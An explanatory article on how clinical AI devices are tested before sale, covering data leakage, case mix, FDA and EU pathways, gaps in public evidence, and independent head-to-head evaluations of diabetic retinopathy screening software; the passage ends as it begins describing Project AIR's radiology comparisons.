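# Independent withheld test sets as evidence for regulators of clinical AI, and why companies may prefer their own data

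## How clinical AI is tested before it is sold

Clinical AI is software that uses machine learning to help clinicians diagnose, monitor or treat patients. A typical product takes in a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a heart tracing and returns a mark on the image, a risk score or an alert. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, publishes a list of the AI products it has authorised for sale. The list had 1,614 products by September 2026, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026).

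Before selling a clinical AI product, a company has to satisfy a regulator that it works. The usual evidence is a test in which the company runs the finished software on past patient records for which somebody has already established the right answer, and counts how often the software agrees. The company usually chooses the records too. An alternative is a withheld test set, a collection of cases that an independent body, the test holder, never releases to developers. The test holder runs each product on the cases and publishes the results in a fixed format, called a benchmark report. Regulators today rely mostly on manufacturers' own tests, and the case for changing that depends on the details of how those tests work.

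### Training, tuning and test data

Developers of machine-learning software give an algorithm many examples, rather than writing rules for recognising a tumour, and the algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs fit the examples. The FDA's glossary of digital health terms sorts these examples by use. Developers use training data to build the model and tuning data to compare a small number of trained models and choose one. Test data play no part in training and are used only to estimate how well the finished product performs. Many researchers call tuning data "validation data", but the FDA avoids that term because validation in device law means, roughly, confirming that a device meets the needs of its intended use (the manufacturer's statement of what the product does, and for which patients and users).

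A test result means little if the test cases resemble the training cases too closely. *Regulatory considerations for medical imaging AI/ML devices in the United States* (Petrick, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a review by FDA staff, calls for test data from different patients and clinical sites than the training data. Two scans of one patient are not independent, so all of a patient's images belong together, in either the training set or the test set. Splitting them causes leakage, meaning that information about test cases reaches the model or its developers, by any route, before the test.

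The least independent test is an internal split, in which a developer randomly sets aside part of one dataset, often from a single hospital, for testing. The patients in the two parts differ, but the scanners, the staff's habits and the referral patterns are the same. Cross-validation makes fuller use of the data. The developer divides the dataset into *k* equal parts, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for each part and averages the results. Hill (2024), in *AI in imaging*, cites a systematic review in which studies with a separately collected test set reported much lower accuracy than studies that relied on cross-validation.

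A manufacturer can run a stronger test, called external validation, on cases from hospitals or periods that it did not use in development. But it still decides which hospitals to approach, which cases to leave out and when it has collected enough. For a regulator's purposes, these cases are still internal data because the manufacturer collected, bought or selected them.

If an independent body assembles the test cases, the manufacturer can't choose them. Universities and medical societies have published many such collections, with answers. But once a collection is public, any developer can train on it, knowingly or not, or try twenty versions of a product on it and report the best result. A withheld test set is also assembled independently, but it isn't published. The developer's software is run where the cases are held, and the developer receives the results but not the cases.

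### Measuring accuracy

Testing a clinical AI product requires a reference standard, the accepted answer for each case. The quality of these standards varies widely. For a suspected cancer, the standard may be a biopsy result. For a faint shadow on an X-ray, it may be the majority view of three radiologists, in which case the product's score measures agreement with those three people.

Two measures compare a product's results with the reference standard. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the product flags, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it correctly leaves unflagged. If a hospital runs a product with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients, 10% of whom have the disease, the product will correctly flag 90 of the 100 patients with the disease and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 without it.

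| | Diseased (100) | Healthy (900) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 810 | 820 |

The product flags 90 of the 100 diseased patients. It also wrongly flags 90 of the 900 healthy patients, or 10%. A clinician who sees a flag wants to know how likely the patient is to be ill. This probability, called the positive predictive value, is 90 out of 180, or 50%. The negative predictive value, the share of unflagged patients who are healthy, is 810 out of 820, or about 99%.

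Predictive values depend on prevalence, the share of patients who have the disease:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

With half the patients diseased, the same product has a positive predictive value of 90%. In a screening programme where one person in 200 is ill, the figure falls to about 4%. Manufacturers often enrich their test sets with diseased cases, since a natural sample would contain too few to measure sensitivity well. Petrick and colleagues accept this within limits. If the enrichment depends only on whether the disease is present, sensitivity and specificity do not shift. They can shift if the case mix changes in other ways, for instance if the diseased cases are mostly advanced tumours that anybody would spot. (Case mix means the proportions of disease stages, patient groups, sites and equipment in a set of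 cases.)

Most products compute a score and flag the patient when the score passes a threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but raises more false alarms. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises this trade-off across all thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. A product with a high AUC can still have a badly chosen threshold, whether the threshold comes preset or the hospital has to set it.

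All of these figures can describe the software alone, which the FDA calls standalone performance. When a clinician has to interpret the output, the agency generally also wants a reader study. In the common design, radiologists or pathologists read a set of cases with and without the software, and the manufacturer compares their accuracy. Reader studies are often retrospective, meaning they use existing records. The readers usually see the images without the patient's history, and they see more disease than they would on an ordinary working day. A prospective study collects new data after it begins, which takes longer but is closer to clinical practice.

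### Who authorises a product, and on whose evidence

The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. Class III devices, the riskiest, include mechanical heart valves and generally need premarket approval, which requires valid scientific evidence giving reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most image-analysis software is in class II and usually goes through the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that the new product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a comparable device already lawfully on the market. A low- or moderate-risk product without a predicate can go through the De Novo process, which the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request* describes. A successful De Novo request creates a new device type, with rules that may include specific tests, and later products of that type can use the first as a predicate for a 510(k).

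Of the 903 FDA-approved AI devices counted in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025), 877 were cleared through the 510(k) pathway, 22 went through De Novo requests and 2 through premarket approval. A 510(k) clearance requires the manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally marketed. The rules for a device type can also demand standalone results or a reader study, but a product can reach the market without any trial showing that patients did better because of it. Many AI tools used in health care fall outside the FDA's oversight, according to a *JAMA* report quoted in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* (Tobey, Carr and colleagues, 2026).

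On all of these routes, the manufacturer normally supplies both the data and the results. The FDA instructs 510(k) applicants to describe their tests and submit the results in enough detail for a reviewer to judge whether the tests were sound and relevant to the intended use. Reviewers can object to the design, ask for more cases or refuse clearance, but they do not ordinarily run the software on their own cases. According to Petrick and colleagues, the data come from the manufacturer's own collection, other private collections, public datasets and potentially synthetic images. They also write that the agency is "particularly concerned" about whether results from company studies with a narrow range of patients and sites apply to practice nationwide.

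The European Union has no central agency that authorises devices. The manufacturer writes a clinical evaluation, and for all but the lowest-risk products a notified body checks the file and issues a certificate, after which the manufacturer may put the CE mark on the product. National authorities designate the notified bodies, many of which are private companies, and the manufacturer picks one and pays its fees. In the United Kingdom, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees the market and "approved bodies" do the equivalent checking. Great Britain also accepts CE-marked devices. Hill reported in January 2024 that the MHRA planned to admit products on the strength of an FDA clearance or approval, which would make the FDA's assessment of a manufacturer's tests count in the United Kingdom as well as the United States.

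The FDA, the MHRA and Health Canada agreed on ten principles of good machine-learning practice in 2021. Two of them are that test sets should be independent of training sets and that tests should reflect clinically relevant conditions. None of the ten covers who should choose or hold the test data.

### The public evidence behind authorised products

When the FDA updated its list of AI-enabled medical devices in July 2025, it released summaries but left out most of what applicants had submitted, according to Carey's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. The FDA also says the list is not exhaustive. Both limits apply to every survey of these devices, and a study that seems to be missing may be in a confidential file.

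Windecker and colleagues checked whether the FDA's public documents mentioned any clinical performance study for each of the 903 AI devices on its list at the end of August 2024. The documents reported a study for 505 devices (56%), stated that there had been none for 218 (24%), and gave no information either way for the other 180. Sensitivity was publicly available for only 183 of the 505, specificity for 176, and results by sex for 145. The documents did not give the study's design for about half of the 505. Of the rest, 193 studies were retrospective, 41 were prospective without randomisation, and 12 were randomised trials.

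This count measures only disclosure, not whether the 505 products are more accurate than the rest or whether the studies were good. A missing clinical study is not always a problem, since the list includes software that sharpens an image or traces the outline of an organ, for which bench tests may be enough.

The published studies tend to be small. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* covers 691 devices cleared up to 2023 and reports a median sample size of 300 among the 323 devices with a published figure. If 10% of 300 patients are diseased, sensitivity is measured on 30 people. A product that flags 27 of them has a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 73% to 98%. Enriching the set until half the patients are diseased narrows the interval to roughly 84% to 94%, but not for any subgroup of those patients. The number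 of sites was public for only 127 devices, with a median of four.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, checked whether AI devices had been tested in trials that followed patients. They searched the FDA's summaries of every AI device authorised up to 5 December 2025 for trial registration numbers and looked for matching publications. They linked 34 of the 1,357 devices (2.5%) to registered prospective trials, although their own table classes four of the 34 as retrospective. Twelve of the trials had posted results. The main outcome in three trials was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live independently. In 28 of the other 31, it was diagnostic accuracy or another stand-in for such outcomes. Companies sponsored 32 of the 34 trials. Only three trials were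 of radiology devices, although radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices authorised.

The figure of 3 in 1,357 is striking, but the search for registrations started from the FDA's summaries, so it could miss trials that hospitals ran after clearance, as well as any study that nobody registered. There was also no comparison group of devices without AI, and the figure might be just as low for many ordinary class II devices. The count supports a narrower conclusion, that for almost all of these products, a clinician who searches the official record for public proof of benefit to patients will not find it. A withheld test set would not provide that proof, because it measures accuracy. It is relevant to the problem that Windecker and colleagues documented, the shortage of accuracy figures that an outsider can check.

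The number of AI devices that have had a prospective test depends heavily on how "prospective" is defined, so a count quoted without its definition can make the field look more careful or more reckless than it is. MedTech Dive reported an older count that found prospective tests for 148 of 292 devices with validation data. That count included any test in patient care or on data from after the start of a trial. Windecker and colleagues used a longer list of devices but could identify only 53 with prospective tests, and they could not classify half of the studies they found.

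Two groups have used recalls to look for a link between missing evidence and later problems. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices (6.3%) had a total of 182 recall events, 109 of them for diagnostic or measurement errors, and 43% of the events came within a year of clearance. After adjusting for company type, year and specialty, devices without reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7).

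*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives a less clear-cut result. It re-examined the 903 devices in the 2025 survey, of which 43 had been recalled. The unadjusted recall rates were 2.6% for devices with a clinical study, 7.8% for those without one and 7.2% for those whose documents lacked this information. But 29 of the 43 recalled products combined software with hardware, which can fail for reasons unrelated to an algorithm's accuracy. After Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other features, missing information about a study was associated with a hazard of recall 1.39 times as high, with a 95% credible interval of 0.84 to 3.52, which is consistent with no effect. They still report an association because their threshold was an 80% probability that the hazard was higher.

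The two studies draw on largely the same FDA list, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Neither can show that better testing would have prevented a recall, since careful companies may both test more and build better products. Recalls are also a poor measure of accuracy. A company recalls a device only after somebody notices a fault, and people may never have a reason to check a product that misses a few more cancers than its label suggests.

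## How a company's own test data can mislead, and the case for trusting it

When a manufacturer tests its own product, its choices about the data can raise the reported accuracy without improving the product. Usually nobody is lying, and nobody may even notice. Manufacturers can reply that regulators already ask for safeguards, and that they are best placed to collect the right cases.

### Leakage through patients, sites and scanners

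Keeping all of a patient's images in the same dataset prevents the most basic kind of leakage, but developers can easily break this rule by accident. In pathology, a digitised tissue slide is usually too large for a model to process whole, so developers cut it into small tiles. If they assign the tiles to training and test sets at random, tiles from one slide end up in both. Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues (2022) write in *Recommendations on compiling test datasets for evaluating artificial intelligence solutions in pathology* that a substantial number of published studies have this flaw.

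Hospitals can be a source of leakage too. Laboratories stain tissue slightly differently, so a model can learn to recognise which laboratory a sample came from. If one hospital contributes mostly cancers and another mostly benign tissue, the model can often get the right answer by recognising the hospital, and this works equally well on test cases from the same two hospitals. Homeyer and colleagues cite an analysis of The Cancer Genome Atlas, a large collection of tumour data from many hospitals. The analysis found that accuracy often looked too high when development and test data shared a site, and that the usual colour corrections did not stop models from learning site-specific features.

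Equipment can have the same effect. The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance for manufacturers, gives the example of melanoma photographs that include a ruler. A model that has learned to detect rulers will do well on any test photographs taken the same way, so the results will not reveal the problem. Three FDA statisticians, Chen, Lu and Simonetti, warn in *Practical Statistical Considerations for the Clinical Validation of AI/ML-enabled Medical Diagnostic Devices* (2023) that accuracy can also look too high when the training and test data come from a single health care system, so testing at a sister hospital may not be enough.

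### A favourable case mix

Suppose that a product detects 95% of advanced cancers and 70% of early ones. Its overall sensitivity depends on how many of each the test set contains:

sensitivity = (share advanced × 95%) + (share early × 70%)

The same software scores 90% when 80% of the cancers in the test set are advanced, but 80% when only 40% are advanced. Neither test involves leakage or dishonesty. A company could end up with the first set innocently, for instance by asking hospitals for confirmed cancers and receiving mostly those that were easy to confirm.

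Case mix can also reverse a comparison. Suppose that a rival product detects 90% of advanced cancers and 80% of early ones:

| Cancers in the test set | First product | Rival product |
|---|---|---|
| 80% advanced, 20% early | 90% | 88% |
| 40% advanced, 60% early | 80% | 84% |

If each company tests on its own cases, a regulator can't tell from their headline figures which product is better. The FDA's draft therefore calls for testing a product and its comparator on the same patients. Specificity also depends on the cases tested. A product will raise fewer false alarms on healthy volunteers than on patients with benign lumps, whom a clinic has to tell apart from cancer patients.

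Averages can also hide a group of patients for whom the product works badly. Homeyer and colleagues call this "hidden stratification" and report that the differences in performance can exceed 20%. The group is often a small one, such as patients with a rare form of the disease, so it barely affects the overall score.

### Discarded cases

Many products have a quality filter that rejects blurred or badly framed images without giving a result. Chen and colleagues imagine two phone apps that use the same diagnostic model to detect a skin disease, but one has a stricter filter. The stricter app will probably look more accurate, because many of the extra images it rejects are of good quality but hard to diagnose.

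Suppose that 100 people with the disease use the stricter app, which rejects 20 of their photographs and flags 76 of the other 80. The company can report a sensitivity of 95%. Chen and colleagues recommend also calculating a worst case, which counts every rejected photograph as an error and here gives a sensitivity of 76%. The rejections may also be informative. If the app rejects 20% of photographs from people with the disease but only 10% from people without it, a rejection doubles the odds that a person has the disease.

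A built-in filter that rejects poor scans during the test will at least reject similar ones in the clinic. But if the company's staff remove poor scans by hand before the test, the product will still receive such scans in practice, and nobody will have tested its answers on them. Homeyer and colleagues therefore want test sets to keep artefacts and atypical images that fall within the intended use. They concede that the boundary between usable and unusable images is fuzzy. Someone therefore has to judge which images to keep, and in a company test that person usually works for the company or under its instructions.

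### A reference standard set by people close to development

Clinicians who can see the product's output while setting the reference standard may lean towards that output. If they would have disagreed with the product on 10 of 100 cases but give way on half of them, the measured agreement rises from 90% to 95%. Hadd, a regulatory affairs director at the testing company Natera, quotes FDA guidance on a related error in evaluating diagnostic tests. A company that compares a new test with a procedure that incorporates the same test will tend to overestimate how well the two agree.

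A panel that labels test cases without seeing the product's output can still miss the product's errors. Suppose the same three radiologists label both the training and test cases, and they habitually call a certain harmless shadow suspicious. The product learns to make the same mistake, and the panel then marks it as correct. Homeyer and colleagues recommend using several observers from different hospitals or laboratories and recording any disagreement that remains.

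### Thresholds and repeated looks

A company that sees the test scores before it fixes the operating threshold can fit the threshold to those patients. If the set has 30 diseased patients, each one accounts for more than three percentage points of sensitivity. Lowering the threshold to just below the scores of two missed patients adds nearly seven points, and specificity does not fall if no healthy patient scored between the old and new thresholds. The next 30 patients will have different scores, so the gain may not carry over to them. The same adjustment gains very little in a test set of thousands.

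A company can similarly benefit from chance by testing many versions of a product. Suppose that ten versions all have a true sensitivity of 85%, and the company tries each on the same 100 diseased patients. If the versions' errors are unrelated, the best result will be about 90% on average. In practice, versions of one product tend to miss the same patients, which makes the gain smaller. Under Homeyer and colleagues' rule, a developer may use a test set only once, on the finished product.

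A company can also analyse one version's results repeatedly as the cases come in. Suppose a test has a 2.5% chance of passing a product that should fail. If the company analyses all the results so far after each of five equal batches and stops at the first pass, that chance rises to about 7%.

### Reporting only the best study

A company that runs several studies can publish the most flattering one, and outsiders are unlikely to notice, at least in Europe. In *Public evidence on AI products for digital pathology*, Matthews, McGenity and colleagues (2024) searched for evidence on 26 AI products that companies could sell in the European Economic Area or Great Britain. They found a peer-reviewed external validation study for 11 of them. Only four of the 23 publications they found on the products were independent, meaning the company had neither funded the study nor supplied an author. Seven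 of the 15 products with a publication had received regulatory approval before their first publication appeared.

For 24 of the 26 products, the manufacturer had certified its own compliance under older EU rules, without outside review. Newer rules put most such software in a higher risk class that requires outside review, but they allow a transition period for products already certified. Companies did not have to publish the evidence behind a certification, even in summary. Matthews and colleagues did not find that companies had hidden bad results, and some of the missing studies may be good ones that nobody wrote up, but a buyer could not tell whether that was the case.

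### The safeguards regulators ask for

The FDA's draft guidance covers all of these routes. The agency issued it in January 2025, and MedTech Dive reported in April 2026 that a final version was planned. In October, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reported that AI was among the agency's guidance priorities for fiscal year 2027. Even final guidance is only a recommendation, and a company may take another approach that meets the underlying law.

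| Safeguard | Routes it closes | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Test cases from sites not used in development | Leakage through patients, sites and scanners | The company picks the sites |
| Developers cannot see the test data | Tuning the model or threshold to the test cases | Both teams work for the same company |
| Protocol and analysis plan fixed in advance | Late exclusions, moved thresholds, early stopping | The plan itself can favour the product |
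| Reference panel cannot see the product's output | A panel that leans towards the product | Habits the panel shares with the people who labelled the training data |
| Results by subgroup | Overall scores that depend on case mix | Small subgroups and unrecorded differences |
| An account of every enrolled patient, and a check on rejected images | Discarded cases | Cases left out before enrolment |
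| A justification for any repeated test | Repeated looks, reporting only the best study | The company has to disclose the repeats |

The ten principles of Good Machine Learning Practice are much less detailed. The principle on independence, which Hadd also quotes, calls for developers to consider and address every source of dependence between training and test data, including patients, data acquisition and sites. That covers leakage, but even a fully independent test set can have a favourable case mix. On case mix, the FDA suggests in its draft that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, and it asks companies to compare their test patients with the intended population by disease severity, demographics and equipment.

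Subgroup results are the most useful protection against a misleading case mix. A reviewer who knows the product detects 95% of advanced cancers and 70% of early ones can work out its sensitivity for any mixture of the two. But a test set of 30 cancers, 80% of them advanced, has only six early ones. If the product finds four of the six, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to early cancer runs from about 22% to 96%. The agency wants a reasonable number of patients in each subgroup, but expects a subgroup to be large enough for a proper statistical test only when the company makes a specific claim about it.

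Fixing the test plan in advance works well to keep a company from changing it later, but does less to keep the company from using what it already knows to design a favorable test. A company that has learned from pilot studies that its product performs poorly with older scanners can write a protocol that recruits hospitals with new ones, and then follow it exactly.

Reviewers also depend on the company's description of its own controls. The FDA asks how a company kept test data away from its developers, but when it reviews a 510(k), it generally does not assess compliance with quality-system rules, which govern how a company designs and checks its products. So the agency may not have verified a company's claim that its developers never saw the test data.

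### The case for the manufacturer's data

The best argument for internal data is that they can match the intended use exactly. A product for portable chest X-rays in intensive care should be tested on portable chest X-rays taken in intensive care, on the machines those units use. An independent collection of ordinary outpatient X-rays would be a worse test, even if it had been strictly withheld. Case mix can also favour the manufacturer's data. If 80% of the cancers in the clinics that will use the product are advanced, 90% is the right sensitivity, and an independent set with 40% advanced cancers would understate it by ten points.

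Internal data can also come with better records. Petrick and colleagues advise developers to collect each patient's demographics, family history and reason for the examination, along with lesion size, scanner settings and other test results. Nobody can analyse the relevant subgroups without these details, which are often impossible to recover years later. Homeyer and colleagues recommend collecting test data prospectively, under one protocol, because existing datasets were usually compiled for another purpose. Prospective collection is expensive, but a company with a product to sell has a reason to pay for it. But an independent body with enough money could do the same, and most of the company studies that Windecker and colleagues could classify were retrospective.

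A regulator can also audit a manufacturer's data. The FDA's draft asks companies to identify the clinical sites, the collection period and the rules for including patients, and to account for everyone enrolled. An investigator who doubts a result can trace it to hospital records. A manufacturer can't audit a withheld test set in the same way, so if the reference standard is wrong for some cases, the company can't examine them and object.

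A person who knowingly makes a materially false statement to a US federal agency can go to prison for up to five years under section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code. Every 510(k) must include a statement that the submitter believes the information to be truthful and complete. A company also has commercial reasons to measure accuracy honestly, since its customers have to correct the product's mistakes. Homeyer and colleagues, whose committee included commercial developers, suggest that a thorough evaluation can be an important marketing tool.

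### When selected results are more informative than random ones

Economic theory offers a less obvious defence of trusting a company's own data. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) ask whether an evaluator learns more from results that an interested party has selected or from the same number of random results. In their basic model, each result is X = θ + ε, where θ is the true quality and ε is random noise. The interested party sees *k* results and shows the evaluator the *n* highest. The evaluator expects this and adjusts for it.

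By analogy, a student who chooses whichever of five exam questions suits them best will do better than on a random question, so the examiner marks more strictly. But luck with the question matters less, so the answer may be a better guide to ability.

The same can happen with accuracy studies. Suppose a company runs ten studies, and the noise in each follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of four percentage points. The best result will be about six points too high on average, but this error is fairly predictable, with a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. A regulator that knows it is looking at the best of ten can subtract six points and get a better estimate than one random study would give.

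This works because very high values are rare in a normal distribution, so the best results from different batches of ten lie close together. With exponential noise, where extreme values are more common, the best of ten varies about 1.24 times as much as a single result, and selection harms the evaluator. The Gumbel distribution is the boundary between the two cases, because selection then raises the results without changing their spread. For *n* = 1, Di Tillio and colleagues show more generally that a larger *k* helps the evaluator when −log *F* is log-concave (its logarithm curves downwards) and harms the evaluator when −log *F* is log-convex, where *F* is the cumulative distribution of the noise. For larger *n*, they prove a similar result with a stricter condition on *f*/*F*, where *f* is the density of the noise.

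The model fits clinical AI only in part. One reason is that it compares selected and random samples of the same size. If the regulator could see all ten studies, their average would have a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, lower than either alternative. Di Tillio and colleagues show that an evaluator may still prefer a small selected sample if examining results takes enough time or money, but a regulator would need fairly little of either to read nine more reports.

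The regulator also has to know, or correctly infer, how many studies the company ran. Subtracting six points from every submission penalises a company that ran one study and reported it, while subtracting nothing rewards a company that ran ten. In one version of the model, the evaluator can't see *k* but infers it from the other side's costs and incentives. A real regulator deals with companies of very different sizes and has much less information to infer it from.

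The type of selection also matters. Di Tillio and colleagues find that truncation, which removes all results on one side of a cut-off, harms the evaluator when the noise is normally distributed, even though picking the highest results helps. Selecting individual patients can be worse still, because the product either detects the disease or misses it. A company with data on 1,000 diseased patients could submit only 100 whom the product flagged correctly. Any product with a sensitivity of at least 10% on the full set could then score 100%, so even a regulator who knew exactly what the company had done would learn almost nothing. The theorem is a good reason not to dismiss selected evidence automatically, and to make companies disclose every study they ran.

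### What remains in dispute

Audits and criminal penalties are good remedies for fraud, but most ways of getting a flattering result do not involve fraud. A company that recruits three hospitals with excellent scanners, and describes them accurately, has not lied. The regulator can ask for more sites, but it has to suspect a problem first.

The two sides also disagree about whose case mix is more realistic, and neither can easily prove its point. Homeyer and colleagues note that developers can usually give only a rough description of the full range of images a product will be used on, so nobody can check a test set against it precisely. A company may know its customers' patients better than an independent body does, but it may also define the intended population to fit the cases it was able to collect.

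Verifying a company's test data is another problem. Homeyer and colleagues concluded in 2022 that neither US nor EU rules clearly specified how to meet the requirements for test data or how to check that a company had met them. They preferred to have an independent body without conflicts of interest run the tests on unpublished data. The FDA's 2025 draft is far more specific about what companies should document, but it leaves them in control of the test data.

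Internal data also can't show how much these choices matter. Better paperwork may be enough if they typically add one percentage point to a product's sensitivity, but probably not if they add ten. The only way to find out is to run the same products on cases that their manufacturers did not choose.

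## What independent tests of commercial products have found

Independent researchers have run such tests mainly on software that reads eye photographs and chest X-rays. Several products did as well as their manufacturers had claimed, and some did much worse. In one comparison of products sold for similar purposes, the best found more than three times as many cancers as the worst.

### The Veterans Affairs study

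Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. Screening programmes photograph the retinas of people with diabetes and refer those with signs of serious damage to a specialist. Doctors call these cases "referable".

In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study*, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues (2021) ran seven products from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 US veterans. Two Veterans Affairs health systems, in Seattle and Atlanta, had taken the photographs between 2006 and 2018. The products had to analyse every image regardless of quality, so no company could benefit from rejecting poor images. The researchers compared the products' results with the patients' original grades. Routine grades contain mistakes, so a random sample of 7,379 images also received a second, masked grading with arbitration, according to Retina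 Today.

In a study of seven products for detecting diabetic eye disease, sensitivity for referable disease ranged from 51.0% to 85.9% and specificity from 60.4% to 83.7%. Cleland, Tufail and colleagues (2025) report in *Independent and openly reported head-to-head comparative validation studies of AI medical devices* that these results were worse than those from the companies' own tests. UW Medicine's *AI algorithms detect diabetic eye disease inconsistently* names the five companies as Eyenuk, Retina-AI Health, Airdoc, Retmarker and OphtAI. The companies asked the researchers not to link products to results, and the researchers agreed, so a hospital cannot tell from the study which product missed about half of the referable cases.

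### The English screening evaluation

A larger British study named every product. *Automated retinal image analysis systems to triage for grading of diabetic retinopathy* (Rudnicka, Shakespeare and colleagues, 2025) used all the visits to the North East London screening programme in 2021 and 2022, a total of 202,886 visits by 126,365 people, with about 1.2 million images. The team invited 25 companies whose products had, or might soon have, the necessary CE mark to submit software within 15 months, and eight took part.

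The software ran on a secure server that the researchers controlled. The companies never saw the human grades, and nobody had used the images to develop any of the products. The data were therefore close to a withheld test set, although the screening programme will share an anonymised version on reasonable request.

The reference standard was the final human grade for the patient's worse eye. Up to three people grade each visit, but a second grader sees only the visits in which the first found retinopathy, plus 10% of the rest. If the first grader missed disease, a product that detected it therefore usually got no credit. The researchers counted a result as positive if the product detected any retinopathy, could not assess the images or failed to run, so a product could not improve its score by rejecting difficult images.

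| Product | Sensitivity, all referable disease | Sensitivity, proliferative retinopathy | Visits without retinopathy flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 99.5% | 61.4% |
| EyeArt 3.0.0 (Eyenuk) | 98.2% | 99.4% | 26.4% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 95.8% | 97.5% | 50.6% |
| OphtAI 2.3 (Evolucare) | 89.8% | 95.8% | 13.2% |
| DRISTi 2.0 (Artelus) | 87.2% | 98.7% | 38.9% |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 97.1% | 8.6% |
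| MONA | 84.2% | 96.8% | 4.3% |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 97.7% | 18.2% |

All eight products were good at finding proliferative retinopathy, the most advanced stage, with sensitivity ranging from 95.8% to 99.5%. With 1,978 such cases in the data, those rates correspond to about 83 and 10 missed cases respectively. The products differed more on mild retinopathy with damage near the centre of the retina, which made up 76% of the referable cases. Sensitivity for this group ranged from 79.5% to 98.3%.

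The NHS expects human graders to exceed 85% sensitivity and 80% specificity for referable disease. Six of the eight products met the sensitivity standard, but only Remidio met both. The specificity standard is strict for these products because it counts a flag for mild retinopathy that needs no referral as an error, even though the retinopathy is present. A false alarm also matters less in the use that Rudnicka and colleagues propose, in which the software sorts visits and people grade only the ones it flags. This would reduce the number of visits people grade by between 26% (with NEC) and 77% (with MONA).

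Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that the products matched or beat the first human grader on the more serious grades of disease, but this depends on how the human graders are scored. First graders marked 95.8% of the proliferative cases as referable, and all eight products matched or beat that figure. However, the products got credit for flagging any retinopathy, and first graders recorded some retinopathy in 98.4% of the same cases, a figure only NEC, EyeArt and DRISTi exceeded. Both comparisons also favour the human graders somewhat, because nobody rechecked most of the visits they had passed as healthy.

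### Results by ethnic group

Rudnicka and colleagues needed about 200,000 visits to get precise results for each main ethnic group, even for proliferative retinopathy, which appears in about 1% of visits. Of the visits they analysed, 39% were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. The false-positive figures below are the share of all visits without referable disease, including those with mild retinopathy, that the product flagged.

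| Product | Sensitivity: White | Black | South Asian | False positives: White | Black | South Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 99.1% | 98.2% | 98.6% | 70.5% | 69.3% | 68.9% |
| EyeArt | 97.8% | 98.5% | 98.3% | 35.8% | 48.1% | 39.7% |
| Eyecheckup AI | 96.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 62.4% | 56.7% | 60.3% |
| OphtAI | 92.4% | 87.4% | 89.3% | 25.2% | 26.7% | 25.5% |
| DRISTi | 91.0% | 83.9% | 86.4% | 54.4% | 37.8% | 38.5% |
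| Remidio | 87.8% | 85.3% | 87.1% | 17.2% | 21.8% | 19.7% |
| MONA | 82.5% | 84.0% | 84.6% | 10.0% | 16.3% | 15.1% |
| Retmarker | 87.6% | 80.3% | 82.8% | 32.5% | 23.6% | 19.4% |

The study's summary describes performance as equitable across groups, which is reasonable for serious disease. For the two most serious grades, a product's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups. But for referable disease as a whole, DRISTi and Retmarker were each about seven points less sensitive in Black patients than in White patients.

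The false positives help to explain these gaps. DRISTi and Retmarker also flagged more White patients who did not have referable disease. They seem to give White patients higher scores whether or not they are ill, so one fixed threshold has different effects in the two groups. OphtAI's sensitivity was five points lower in Black patients, but it did not raise fewer false alarms among them, so its gap looks more like a real loss of accuracy.

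Age may account for part of this. White patients were older on average (64, against 61 for Black and 58 for South Asian patients), and the products performed differently in older people. Among patients with no referable disease, DRISTi flagged 66% of those aged 75 or over and 25% of those aged 30 to 44. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90% in patients under 30 to 76% in those aged 75 or over. Rudnicka and colleagues suspect that cataracts and small pupils spoil the photographs of older patients. Human graders also had more trouble with these photographs.

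A company could not have run this analysis on a test set of ordinary size. The median sample in the FDA's public summaries was 300 patients, and at the London rate only about three of them would have proliferative retinopathy. According to The Ophthalmologist's *World-first platform sets new standard for fair and transparent AI evaluation*, the London team now wants to host approved products centrally, so that screening centres across the country can send in their images.

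### X-rays of hands, chests and bones

Project AIR compares commercial radiology products on images from Dutch hospitals. In *Comparison of Commercial AI Software Performance for Radiograph Lung Nodule Detection*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2024) tested nine of 17 eligible products on data from seven hospitals. The organisers published the results on a public leaderboard, Project AIR's *commercial AI for bone age prediction on hand XR*.

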